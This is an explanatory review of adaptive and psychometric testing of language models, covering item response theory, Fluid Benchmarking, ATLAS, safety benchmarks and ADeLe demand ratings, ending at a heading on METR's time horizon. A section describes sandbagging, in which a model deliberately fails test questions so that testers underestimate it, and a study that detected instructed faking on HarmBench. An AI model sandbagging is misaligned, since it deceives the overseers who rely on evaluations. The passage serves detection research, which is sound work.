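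Some items in these datasets had *negative discrimination*, which means that test-takers with higher ability are less likely to get them right. If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination −1, a test-taker with ability −2 has an 88% chance of getting it right, and one with ability +2 has a 12% chance. In a school exam, a teacher would suspect a mistake in the answer key. With classifiers, the cause is usually a wrong label. *β³-IRT* (2019) found that most of the items with negative discrimination had the wrong label, and that none appeared when all the labels were correct. This check works only if the classifiers were trained on data with few wrong labels, because otherwise the estimates of their abilities become unreliable too. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) adds that unusual examples, not just faulty ones, can have negative discrimination.

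Language benchmarks also contain such items. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, describe the worst one an earlier team found among sixty reading-comprehension questions. The question is why demand for rentals fell, and the answer marked correct is that demand for better housing rose. A plain average gives this item the same weight as any other.

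### Fluid Benchmarking

Developers test a language model repeatedly during *pretraining*, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Each test uses a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. The first checkpoints do little better than chance and the last are far more capable, so no small set of questions suits them all. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues designed an adaptive test for evaluating these checkpoints in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025).

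They calibrated it with answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks:

- ARC Challenge: school science questions (no relation to ARC-AGI)
- GSM8K: mathematical word problems
- HellaSwag: choosing how a description of an everyday scene continues
- MMLU: exam questions from many subjects
- TruthfulQA: questions that invite common false beliefs
- WinoGrande: working out what a pronoun refers to

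Fluid Benchmarking kept 102 pretrained models from the leaderboard and fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark. Every test begins with the same item and then follows the standard adaptive loop, choosing each next item by Fisher information. The test stops after a preset number of items, from 10 to 500 in the experiments, and reports the ability estimate as the score.

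The team also tried a precision-based stopping rule, which ends the test once the standard error is smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Under this rule, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

In their main experiments, Hofmann and colleagues tested 467 checkpoints of six models. They compared Fluid Benchmarking with two simpler methods that draw items at random. One reports the percentage correct and the other estimates the model's ability, so the comparison separates the effect of scoring from the effect of item selection.

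| Measure (lower is better) | Items | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Rank error measures how well a result on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another meant to test the same thing, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. Fluctuation is the sum of the rises and falls between successive checkpoints divided by the overall change, so a steady climb scores about 1. With 100 items, estimating a model's ability accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in rank error, and choosing items adaptively accounts for most of the improvement in fluctuation. With 500 items, adaptive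 selection hardly affects rank error.

Fluid Benchmarking with 500 items also had a lower rank error than the percentage correct on the full benchmarks, 8.3 against 9.1. Its fluctuation was much lower, 4.9 against 23.8, but that comparison is harder to trust because a score on every item should not be noisier than a score on 500 random items, which had a fluctuation of 10.2. The fluctuation measure divides by the overall change, so it can be very large for a benchmark on which a model barely improved.

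Adaptive selection also avoids faulty items, since they tend to have low discrimination. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 items that other researchers had marked as mislabelled, compared with 0.01 in the sets chosen by Fluid Benchmarking.

Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they put all six benchmarks on one ability scale. One of their test models, Amber-6.7B, gets less truthful during pretraining, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA falls, but its estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose on the common scale. The statistical model had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items on which generally stronger models do better, and those items did not show the decline, so the weighting had in effect changed what the test measured. Factor analysis, discussed later, is a way to examine how many abilities such results reflect.

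### ATLAS

ATLAS, which appeared in November 2025, is designed for finished models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated it on five of the same six benchmarks, all but MMLU, and used far more models, between 3,467 and 4,680 per benchmark. They first removed items that more than 95% of models solved, items on which nearly all models gave the same result, and items whose results correlated below 0.1 with the total score. The last filter also removes items with negative discrimination.

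Li and colleagues used the three-parameter model, which allows for guessing. Fitting it to thousands of items at once would take too much computation, so they split each bank into groups of at least 100 items and calibrated each group separately. This gave each group its own scale. The same language models had answered the items in every group, so the team could align the scales by matching the average and spread of those models' results.

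The test starts with an item of average difficulty. After that, it picks at random from the five most informative items, so that it doesn't use the same few every time. It stops when the standard error falls to a chosen threshold, but never before 30 items or after 500. The team tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on models that it had kept out of the calibration. These are the results for the strictest threshold:

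| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
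| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
| ARC Challenge | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

*Ability error* is the average difference between the short test's estimate and the estimate from the whole bank. ATLAS matched or beat 100 random items on every benchmark while using 0.7% to 11% of the bank.

The tests can be this short because the items are very discriminating on the scale of these models. In a Rasch bank with discrimination 1, a standard error of 0.1 would take about 400 perfectly matched items. Reaching it with 41 items requires an average information of 2.4 per item, which implies a discrimination of at least 3.

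However, the estimates are less precise than stated. With a true standard error of 0.1, they would be off by about 0.08 on average, but they were off by about 0.15 on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Some language models may have reached the 500-item limit before the standard error was low enough, which would explain part of the difference. The rest would have to come from the statistical model not fitting the answers exactly.

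Scoring by ability rather than accuracy also changes the rankings. On GSM8K, 23% of models moved by more than ten places, and on HellaSwag 31% did. But ten places is a small move in a list of more than 3,000 models, and ability and accuracy correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 on the two benchmarks. The differences matter most for models with nearly equal scores. Two models both got 83.3% on WinoGrande, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. Li and colleagues explain that the first solved more of the hard items. As with agents A and B earlier, difficulty alone can't produce that gap. The hard items here also had higher discrimination, without which the three-parameter model would discount a success on an item far above a language model's ability as a possible lucky guess.

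The new rankings seem to reflect more than noise. When Li and colleagues split each of five benchmarks at random into two halves, ability rankings agreed better between the halves than accuracy rankings did on every benchmark, although the difference was small on HellaSwag (0.996 versus 0.994). In a tougher check using related tests, the correlation between rankings on MMLU's college and high-school chemistry questions was 0.90 for ability and 0.44 for accuracy. This agreement across related tests is better evidence for ability scores than agreement between short and long versions of one test, because both versions could be wrong in the same way.

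### Predicting the average or replacing it

The ATLAS table also reports accuracy errors, which measure how closely each method predicts a model's ordinary benchmark score. Li and colleagues calculated them by converting each ability estimate into an expected percentage correct and comparing that with the real percentage. By this measure, 100 random items did slightly better than ATLAS on three of the five benchmarks, though ATLAS used fewer items. A tester who wants only the ordinary benchmark score may therefore gain little from adapting the test.

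Several methods aim for just that score. The best known is tinyBenchmarks, which Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024. It groups similar items together, chooses about 100 representatives and gives the same ones to every model. An IRT model then fills in the rest:

predicted score = (n/N) · (share solved of the n items used) + (1 − n/N) · (average predicted chance of success on the others)

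Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and a language model solves 70 of the 100 it attempts. If the IRT model predicts an average success rate of 64% on the other 900, the predicted score on the full benchmark is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 64% = 64.6%. Another method, Alex Kipnis and colleagues' metabench, compresses the same six leaderboard benchmarks to at most 3% of their items.

These methods estimate ability only to predict the average score, so they keep the weights that the benchmark's makers gave the items. Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS report the ability itself, replacing those weights with discriminations estimated from earlier models' results. A tester can check a predicted average by running the full benchmark, but no such check exists for an ability, so the comparisons across related benchmarks matter.

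Li and colleagues criticise tinyBenchmarks because its IRT model, which estimates up to 15 abilities from only 395 models, fits the data badly. They report values between 364 and 647 on a fit statistic for which anything over 0.1 is poor, though figures that extreme suggest that the calculation failed. Poor fit is a serious problem for interpreting the abilities, but it matters less if the predicted average scores are accurate. In predicting those averages, tinyBenchmarks did only slightly worse than 100 random items on four of the five benchmarks and better on HellaSwag.

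### Partial credit and medical questions

Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't suit summaries or translations. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to scores anywhere between 0 and 1. They kept the Rasch curve but use it to predict the average score μ on an item instead of the chance of success. Actual scores vary around μ in a bell curve with variance

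k · μ · (1 − μ)

where k measures how noisy the scores are and plays the part of 1/a² in the two-parameter model. The average discrimination in their nine combinations of dataset and scoring method was 3.17, which makes k about 0.1. One such score is then as informative as ten pass/fail answers with discrimination 1.

Their test also has a different aim, which is to rank several models. It stops giving items to models that are already clearly separated and spends the rest of the budget on close pairs, preferring whichever model of the pair is cheaper to run. In trials with four new models at a time, it used 2% of the items and put about 87% of pairs in the right order, compared with 81% for random items and 85% for a fixed set of the most discriminating items. The fixed set did best on four of the nine combinations and the adaptive test on another four, so the advantage of adapting was small.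 The adaptive test's confident results were right 99% of the time, but it declared 51% of pairs to be ties, compared with 26% in the full data.

More than 40,000 Chinese medical students had already answered the 2,815 questions used in the medical study described earlier, an advantage that few other tests of language models share. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports results for 38 models. Testing each model until the standard error fell to 0.3 took about 37 questions on average, or 1.3% of the bank, which is close to the 41 questions that an ideal Rasch bank would need. The ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the whole bank. However, the models ranged from 0.5 billion to more than 120 billion parameters, and a high correlation is easier to get when the test-takers differ so much.

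### Ten items for a safety benchmark

In August 2026, two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two independent colleagues applied these methods to safety in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks contain harmful requests, and a refusal counts as the correct answer. The requests in OR-Bench-Hard, however, look harmful but are harmless, so the correct response is to help. "Ability" here means a tendency to behave in the way a benchmark rewards, which isn't always a skill.

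The team used the two-parameter model because statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, though the Stanford AIMS Lab says that both models fit AI benchmark data well. With so few language models, ordinary calibration exaggerated the discrimination of the items that appeared most discriminating. When the team calibrated on half the language models and checked against the other half, the 25 most discriminating items on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding a prior that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. The problem is especially serious for adaptive tests because they select the items with the highest estimated discrimination.

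Like tinyBenchmarks, the safety study aimed to predict full benchmark scores. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen items predicted these scores with 18–34% less error than ten random items, and reproduced the full rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Ten items are less than 1% of the more than 1,300 usable items in OR-Bench-Hard. The advantage shrank to 4–21% at 25 items, and at 50 items random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adapting therefore helps most when a test can include only a few items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which appeared two months earlier, also applied Fluid Benchmarking's procedure to safety tests.

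A single safety score would hide a conflict between the benchmarks. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more innocent ones, so results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate strongly and negatively with results on OR-Bench-Hard. If an average includes several benchmarks of harmful requests and only one of innocent ones, a model can raise its score by refusing almost everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores, and say that anyone who combines them should justify the weights.

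### Should adaptive testing become the norm?

Zhuang and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that language models should be tested adaptively. They note that running one model on the full HELM benchmark suite can take more than 4,000 GPU hours or cost $10,000, and that a plain average score ignores differences in the difficulty and quality of questions. They add that ability estimates come with a measure of uncertainty and can put results from different tests on one scale. Adaptive testing also shows each model only part of the question bank, which slows the leaking of questions into training data.

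The argument that adaptive testing saves resources is strong for tests that people repeat often. A developer who checks hundreds of checkpoints can calibrate once and save on every later test. But calibration also takes resources, and Balkır and colleagues estimate that their method breaks even after about 70 models per dataset. A new benchmark may have no earlier test-takers to calibrate from. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) addresses this gap with a rule for ending a test early that needs no calibrated items.

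The tasks that are most expensive to run are also the hardest to calibrate. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests in the Artificial Analysis index, has only 66 tasks. Even if enough models had attempted all of them for calibration, an adaptive test with ATLAS's minimum of 30 items could skip at most 55% of the tasks. An adaptive test can skip a much larger share of a large set of short questions, but those questions are already cheap to run.

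Adaptive tests limit how much of the item bank each model sees. In ATLAS, two models share between 11% and 23% of their items, and the average item goes to fewer than 12% of models. Fluid Benchmarking limits exposure less because every test starts with the same item. Balkır and colleagues also warn that developers could train models on the items that adaptive tests choose most often.

Giving different models different items also raises a question of fairness. Calibration makes the scores comparable, as it does in adaptive exams for nurses, as long as one ability explains the answers. If an item bank mixes law and chemistry, one model may get mostly law questions and another mostly chemistry, and their scores will then partly depend on which subject each happened to get. Testers can require a fixed share of each subject, which Li and colleagues recommend for any shortened benchmark. They can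 also give every model the same short test, as tinyBenchmarks does, but this loses some precision for models far from the middle of the ability range.

### Models that underperform on purpose or learn during the test

A language model that recognises a test might deliberately fail some questions, such as those about dangerous knowledge, so that testers underestimate it. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. An IRT model offers a partial defence because it predicts the pattern of answers expected from a system that isn't sandbagging. A system that fails easy items and solves hard ones stands out even if its total score looks normal.

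Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on HarmBench. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made the models look safer than they were. When models faked caution on only some items, the check caught 80–100% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When they faked it throughout, the check caught 35%. No analysis of a single test can distinguish consistent faking from a different ability. Comparing the result with the same model's earlier ability caught 84% of those cases. The models in the study were following instructions, and the team doesn't claim that the check would catch a model trained to evade it.

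The check is also poorly suited to short adaptive tests. The safety study applied it to 196 items of all difficulties, but an adaptive test chooses items that the model has roughly an even chance of solving, and neither a success nor a failure on such an item looks suspicious. A tester worried about sandbagging should therefore add some very easy items, even though they reveal little about an honest model's ability.

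IRT also assumes that ability stays the same throughout the test. Zhuang and colleagues argue that this holds for a short test in which the test-taker can't learn anything new. The assumption is reasonable for a language model that gets each question in a fresh conversation, since its answers don't change its parameters. It fails for an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning during a game, so testers using IRT would have to treat each whole game as one item and erase the agent's notes between games. Companies can also change a model without changing its name, which is a reason to finish a test quickly.

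### What calibration on earlier models can't tell

Developers of human exams calibrate items on large groups of separate people. Language models are much less independent of one another, because many are modified copies of a few originals and most have learned from similar text. Hofmann and colleagues excluded modified versions for this reason and were left with 102 models, while ATLAS kept thousands.

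Including near-identical models in the calibration can greatly change an item's estimated difficulty. Balkır and colleagues calculate difficulty as ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the item's average score. If five of ten unrelated models solve an item, p is 0.5 and the difficulty is 0. Adding 30 copies of one of the models that failed lowers p to 0.125 (five of 40) and raises the difficulty to 1.9, although the item hasn't changed. The copies also make the calibration look more precise than it is, since 31 near-identical models provide little more evidence than one.

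Zhuang and colleagues see the similarity between models as a strength, because it makes a new model's behaviour predictable from that of earlier ones. Some evidence supports them. Li and colleagues recalibrated the ARC Challenge items without the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then tested that family. The ability error rose only from 0.084 to 0.091, and the accuracy error from 3.2 to 4.4 points. Balkır and colleagues held out three families and found that their adaptive test still ranked the models better on average than random items did. They also found that a fixed set of items did well on most of their combinations but put the models in nearly the reverse order on TruthfulQA. But they tested only one model from each family, so a single swapped pair changes the result greatly.

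Calibrating on people avoids the problem of copies, but *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) warns that a question which reveals a certain trait in humans may not reveal the same trait in an AI system. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call for tests designed specifically for AI. The medical study accepts the limitation and treats its ability scores only as an index of performance on that question bank.

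Newer and stronger models are a harder case than unfamiliar families. When Li and colleagues calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the error in estimated ability rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods that predict a full score from a fixed 10% of the items, calibrating them on the weakest 50% or 70% of models and applying them to the strongest 30%. All but one of the methods did worse than averaging a random sample of items, and the exception was not clearly better. The methods that did worse included one based on IRT. These results are not evidence against adaptive selection itself, but an adaptive test relies on the same kind of calibration, and people are usually most interested in models that are stronger than all earlier ones.

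Such models also run out of suitable items. If every calibration model failed an item, its difficulty can't be estimated from the calibration models' answers. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all such items effectively get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model would soon reach them, and the test would then have no basis for choosing among them. ATLAS removes these items because they don't help separate the calibration models, so its bank lacks the items needed to measure a much stronger model.

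A bank calibrated on people can have the same gap. The medical questions range in difficulty from −1.11 to 1.44, and most are close to zero. A model three units above the average student would answer nearly all of them correctly, so the test would need well over a hundred questions, instead of about 37, to reach its target precision.

Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly with new models. That works, but each update requires several strong models to answer the entire bank, which adaptive testing was meant to avoid. Recalibration also can't rank the difficulty of items that no model has solved yet. For those, testers need to judge difficulty from the task itself, as the ADeLe system does.

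## ADeLe: difficulty rated from what a task demands

Difficulty estimated from earlier models' failures depends on which models were tested. The alternative is to ask what a test-taker would need to know or do to solve the item. The C-test used a formula to do this for letter series. José Hernández-Orallo, one of its designers, later helped develop ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which rates ordinary test questions on 18 scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 15 language models.

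### Eighteen kinds of demand

Each scale runs from 0, for an item that makes no demand of that kind, to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other features that make an item harder. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, websites or earlier tests, so a model may have memorised the answer to an item with a low rating. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need, so putting ten easy sums in one question raises its volume rating but not its quantitative reasoning rating. A separate figure, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

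A written rubric defines the levels of each scale and gives three example tasks per level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an outside analysis of ADeLe, quotes some of the examples for spatial reasoning. Copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing instructions for assembling a complex machine is level 5. For academic knowledge, levels 1 to 5 run from elementary school to graduate study. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues aimed for roughly one person in 10^(l−1) to be able to solve a level-l item, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

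These are the ratings for two of the items, a medical question about a 58-year-old man and a much easier question about a population:

| Scale | Medical question | Population question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 2 | 0 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 1 |
| Verbal expression | 1 | 1 |
| Learning concepts and abstraction | 0 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking | 2 | 1 |
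| Knowing what one knows | 1 | 1 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 1 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge: applied sciences, including medicine | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge: everyday life | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge: formal sciences, such as mathematics | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge: natural sciences | 4 | 0 |
| Knowledge: social sciences and humanities | 0 | 0 |
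| Atypicality | 3 | 0 |
| Volume | 2 | 1 |

A model that fails the medical question could lack medical knowledge, but it is unlikely to have failed because of the arithmetic.

### A language model as rater

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each item on each scale. It received the rubric, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. The full set has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, so this took 289,944 ratings. The human raters in the study needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so having people rate the full set would have been impractical.

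Those raters were five of the paper's authors. They rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three raters per item, then met to settle the larger disagreements. Agreement was measured with an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have. A score of 1 is perfect, and anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. The human raters averaged 0.83 before the meeting, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the ratings they settled on. However, the index is lenient, since two raters who always differed by one level on a six-level scale would still score at least 0.83. GPT-4o's ratings are usually close to the human ones, but they could easily be off by one level.

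### Reading an ability from a success curve

An ordinary item response model has a curve for each item. ADeLe instead draws curves for each language model, showing how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises. The procedure for one scale has three steps.

1. At each level, keep only the items on which no other scale has a higher rating. Both questions in the table demand level 2 in identifying relevant information. The population question stays in, because 2 is its highest rating on any scale. The medical question drops out, because a failure on it would probably have more to do with medicine.
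2. Calculate the share of the remaining items that the model solved at each level.
3. Fit a falling logistic curve to those shares. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. (The software measures the area under the curve, which comes to nearly the same thing if the model solves almost everything at level 0.)

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It solved 62% of the roughly 3,800 items that remained after the first step. If the 699 hardest items were each repeated 500 times, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would be the same. Adding other models to the study would not change its ability score either.

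The resulting profiles show differences that an overall average hides. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and quantitative reasoning, as expected. They also did better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 items tested that ability.

An ability score still depends on the task distribution, though much less than a plain average does, because the mix of items within each level can vary. The Policy Lab imagines one question that demands level 5 in reasoning and little else, and another that demands level 5 on every scale. The second is surely harder, but both count the same way towards the reasoning curve. If a model solves 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second, its success rate at level 5 could be anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix.

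The method is also weak at the top of the scale. The items stop at level 5, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, solved 84% of them. Suppose a model solves 80% of level-5 items. A logistic curve through its results at levels 4 and 5 crosses 50% at level 6.7 if it solves 90% of level-4 items, but at level 9.0 if it solves 85%. A 5-point difference on the easier items would thus change the ability estimate by more than two levels. Zhou and colleagues stabilize their curves by assuming that every model would fail at level 20, but no items exist at that level to test the assumption. In the Policy Lab's analysis of 21 models, the best had passed level 5 on every scale, so measuring stronger ones requires harder items. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10, for items that the first one rates at 5 or more.

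### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will solve. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees) using only an item's 18 ratings and its unguessability as inputs. They compared these predictors with a random forest that used averages of word embeddings, lists of numbers representing the words in a question, and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the full text.

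The table reports two measures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. The *discrimination score* is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Random guessing scores 0.5. The *probability gap* is the average difference between predicted and actual success rates.

| New items come from | Measure | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
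|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | Discrimination score | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Familiar tasks | Probability gap | 1.1 points | 3.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Discrimination score | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Probability gap | 2.2 points | 4.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | Discrimination score | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | Probability gap | 3.7 points | 11.4 points | 12.1 points |

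On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model separated successes from failures just as well as the ratings did. The advantage of the ratings grew as the items became less familiar, as one would hope from general scales. A plain average predicts the same chance of success for every item, so its discrimination score is always 0.5. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training a predictor on the ratings took about 4 seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

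Predictions worsened more for the reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks. The prediction score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a shortage of items hard enough to make the strongest models fail.

These results support the ratings more directly than they support the ability profiles. The random forest learns from the ratings and a model's past results, and does not use the 18 abilities. It did nearly as well with just six scales, so predicting success doesn't seem to require all 18, though having them may make a failure easier to explain.

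### Benchmarks that don't test what they claim

Zhou and colleagues also use these ratings to look for two problems in a benchmark before any model has taken it. A benchmark lacks *specificity* if its items also demand abilities it isn't meant to test, and it lacks *sensitivity* if its items cover too few levels of the ability it is meant to test. For example, a set of civil service examination questions is meant to measure logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score could reflect poor comprehension or missing knowledge. TimeQA and TempReason, two tests of reasoning about time, lack sensitivity because their items cover only a narrow range of difficulty. Across the whole collection, most items demand no spatial reasoning and no understanding of other minds.

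The ADeLe Team later compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with those they were found to measure. The team's validity score is evidently the number of abilities both claimed and measured, divided by the number claimed, measured or both. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, scored 17%, and nine of the 14 scored 0%.

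A benchmark with a score of zero can still be useful. A logic test whose items all demanded level-3 logic would lack sensitivity, but passing it would still require logic, and it would separate systems well above level 3 from those well below. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust benchmark names. If an index groups several benchmarks under "reasoning" and averages their scores, the average may depend heavily on reading or knowledge.

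### Predicting difficulty from the text

Testers can train a program to predict the single difficulty per item that an adaptive test needs. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, using the answers of 172 language models to about 217,000 questions from 22 datasets. A language model turned each question, along with a short description of its dataset, into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converted that list into a difficulty. The researchers chose the formula's weights so that a Rasch model with the predicted difficulties would fit the recorded answers as well as possible.

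The predicted difficulties fitted the answers about as well as difficulties estimated separately for every question, and gave ability estimates of similar quality. A tester with a trained predictor can therefore add a question to an adaptive test's bank without running any models on it.

Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write items at a requested difficulty. They rewarded it more the closer a question's predicted difficulty came to the target. For each request, the model writes 64 candidates, and the program keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest. The average miss was 0.15 units on the Rasch scale, about a tenth of what it was without this training and selection. An adaptive test could use such a generator to fill gaps in its item bank, much as Sun and colleagues did by rewriting existing problems.

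But the team used the same predictor to train the generator, select the best question and measure how far that question's difficulty was from the one requested. If the predictor wrongly rates long-winded questions as hard, the generator will learn to write long-winded questions and still score well. As a partial check, the team generated new items for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and gave them to 35 models. For the eight models kept out of the calibration, abilities measured on generated and original items correlated at 0.81. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.25 to 0.96, and a correlation between abilities doesn't show that each item had the difficulty requested.

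The team's simulations suggest that adaptive selection needs 53% fewer items than random selection on average, and up to 86% fewer, to reach a reliability of 0.95. The absolute item counts are less convincing, because the adaptive test supposedly reached that reliability on AIR-Bench after 31 items, when even perfectly matched Rasch items would require 76. The comparison with random selection may still be roughly right. A much smaller item bank did worse with the same number of questions, which supports generating more items.

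This predictor learns which questions earlier models got wrong, so its difficulties still depend on those models, which is the problem ADeLe set out to solve. ADeLe's ratings don't depend on which models failed, but its standard procedure isn't adaptive, because every model takes all 16,108 items or a lighter set of 6,179 that leaves out items with similar demands and gives nearly the same profiles. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a smaller set of benchmark items. A tester could also use the ratings to pick each next item near a model's estimated ability, although the match would be rough because the levels are whole numbers.

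### A human yardstick

Zhou and colleagues call their scales absolute and independent of any population. The scales are independent of the models tested, but each level still refers to the share of people who could solve an item. Human populations change slowly, while the population of models changes every month, so the human reference makes the scale more stable. It also builds in a human idea of difficulty. People find it hard to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads and easy to tell whether a cup will fit inside a box, and a machine may find the reverse. On such tasks the machine's success curve would be flat or uneven, and its 50% point would mean little.

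When the scales appeared, no one had checked the levels against people in general. The figure of one person in 10^(l−1) was a rule of thumb based partly on education statistics. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calibrate the levels against the world population. The Policy Lab found the extrapolation to all of humanity too fragile to rely on. It instead used results from 183 questions in the TIMSS school survey, and estimated that by 2024 language models had surpassed good students aged 13 and 14 on every group of scales it could compare.

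The choice of scales is another human judgement. Zhou and colleagues adapted them from research on people, animals and machines, and left out abilities such as hearing that don't apply to text. An ability that only machines have, or one that nobody has thought to name, can't appear in the profile. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial list matters little as long as testers check how well it predicts real results. That is a fair answer for prediction, but testers using a list that predicts well can still misidentify why a system failed.

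### Can a language model judge what it can't do?

GPT-4o had to rate items that it couldn't solve. A rater who doesn't see the difficulty in a problem may rate it too low, and the human raters admitted to the same trouble with specialist questions, so the raters' agreement is weakest as evidence for the hardest items. GPT-4o also helped to filter out bad items, graded the answers and was one of the 15 models tested. It was the most predictable of them, perhaps because the team removed items when the two grading models disagreed about its answers. That is likelier than GPT-4o having rated items by what it found hard itself, because it was also the most predictable for the two rival methods, which didn't use its ratings.

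A newer rater might be more accurate, but it could also shift the levels, making old profiles no longer comparable with new ones. Using the same rater throughout avoids this but preserves its mistakes.

### From eighteen abilities to one score

A profile can also attribute a failure to the wrong ability. In one of the Policy Lab's examples, a question demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. A model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science will probably fail because its natural science is too weak. ADeLe counts this as a failure in formal science, the higher demand, and leaves the question out of the natural science curve. A profile is therefore most likely to misdescribe models with uneven abilities, for which it should be most useful.

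Even an accurate profile doesn't determine which of two models is more capable overall, because the ranking depends on how the abilities are combined. If one model has an ability of 6 in quantitative reasoning and 3 in social science, and another has 4.5 in both, their ordinary averages are equal. The harmonic mean, which penalises low values and which the Policy Lab used to combine related scales, is 4 for the first and 4.5 for the second. Giving all 18 scales equal weight would count metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) three times as much as spatial reasoning, because the designers split metacognition into three scales and kept spatial reasoning as one.

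A tester interested in a particular job can avoid weighting the abilities directly. They can collect items that represent the job, have their demands rated, predict the model's chance of success on each item and average the predictions. This gives a single number with a clear meaning, but it is still an average over a chosen task distribution.

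## METR's time horizon: difficulty measured in human working time

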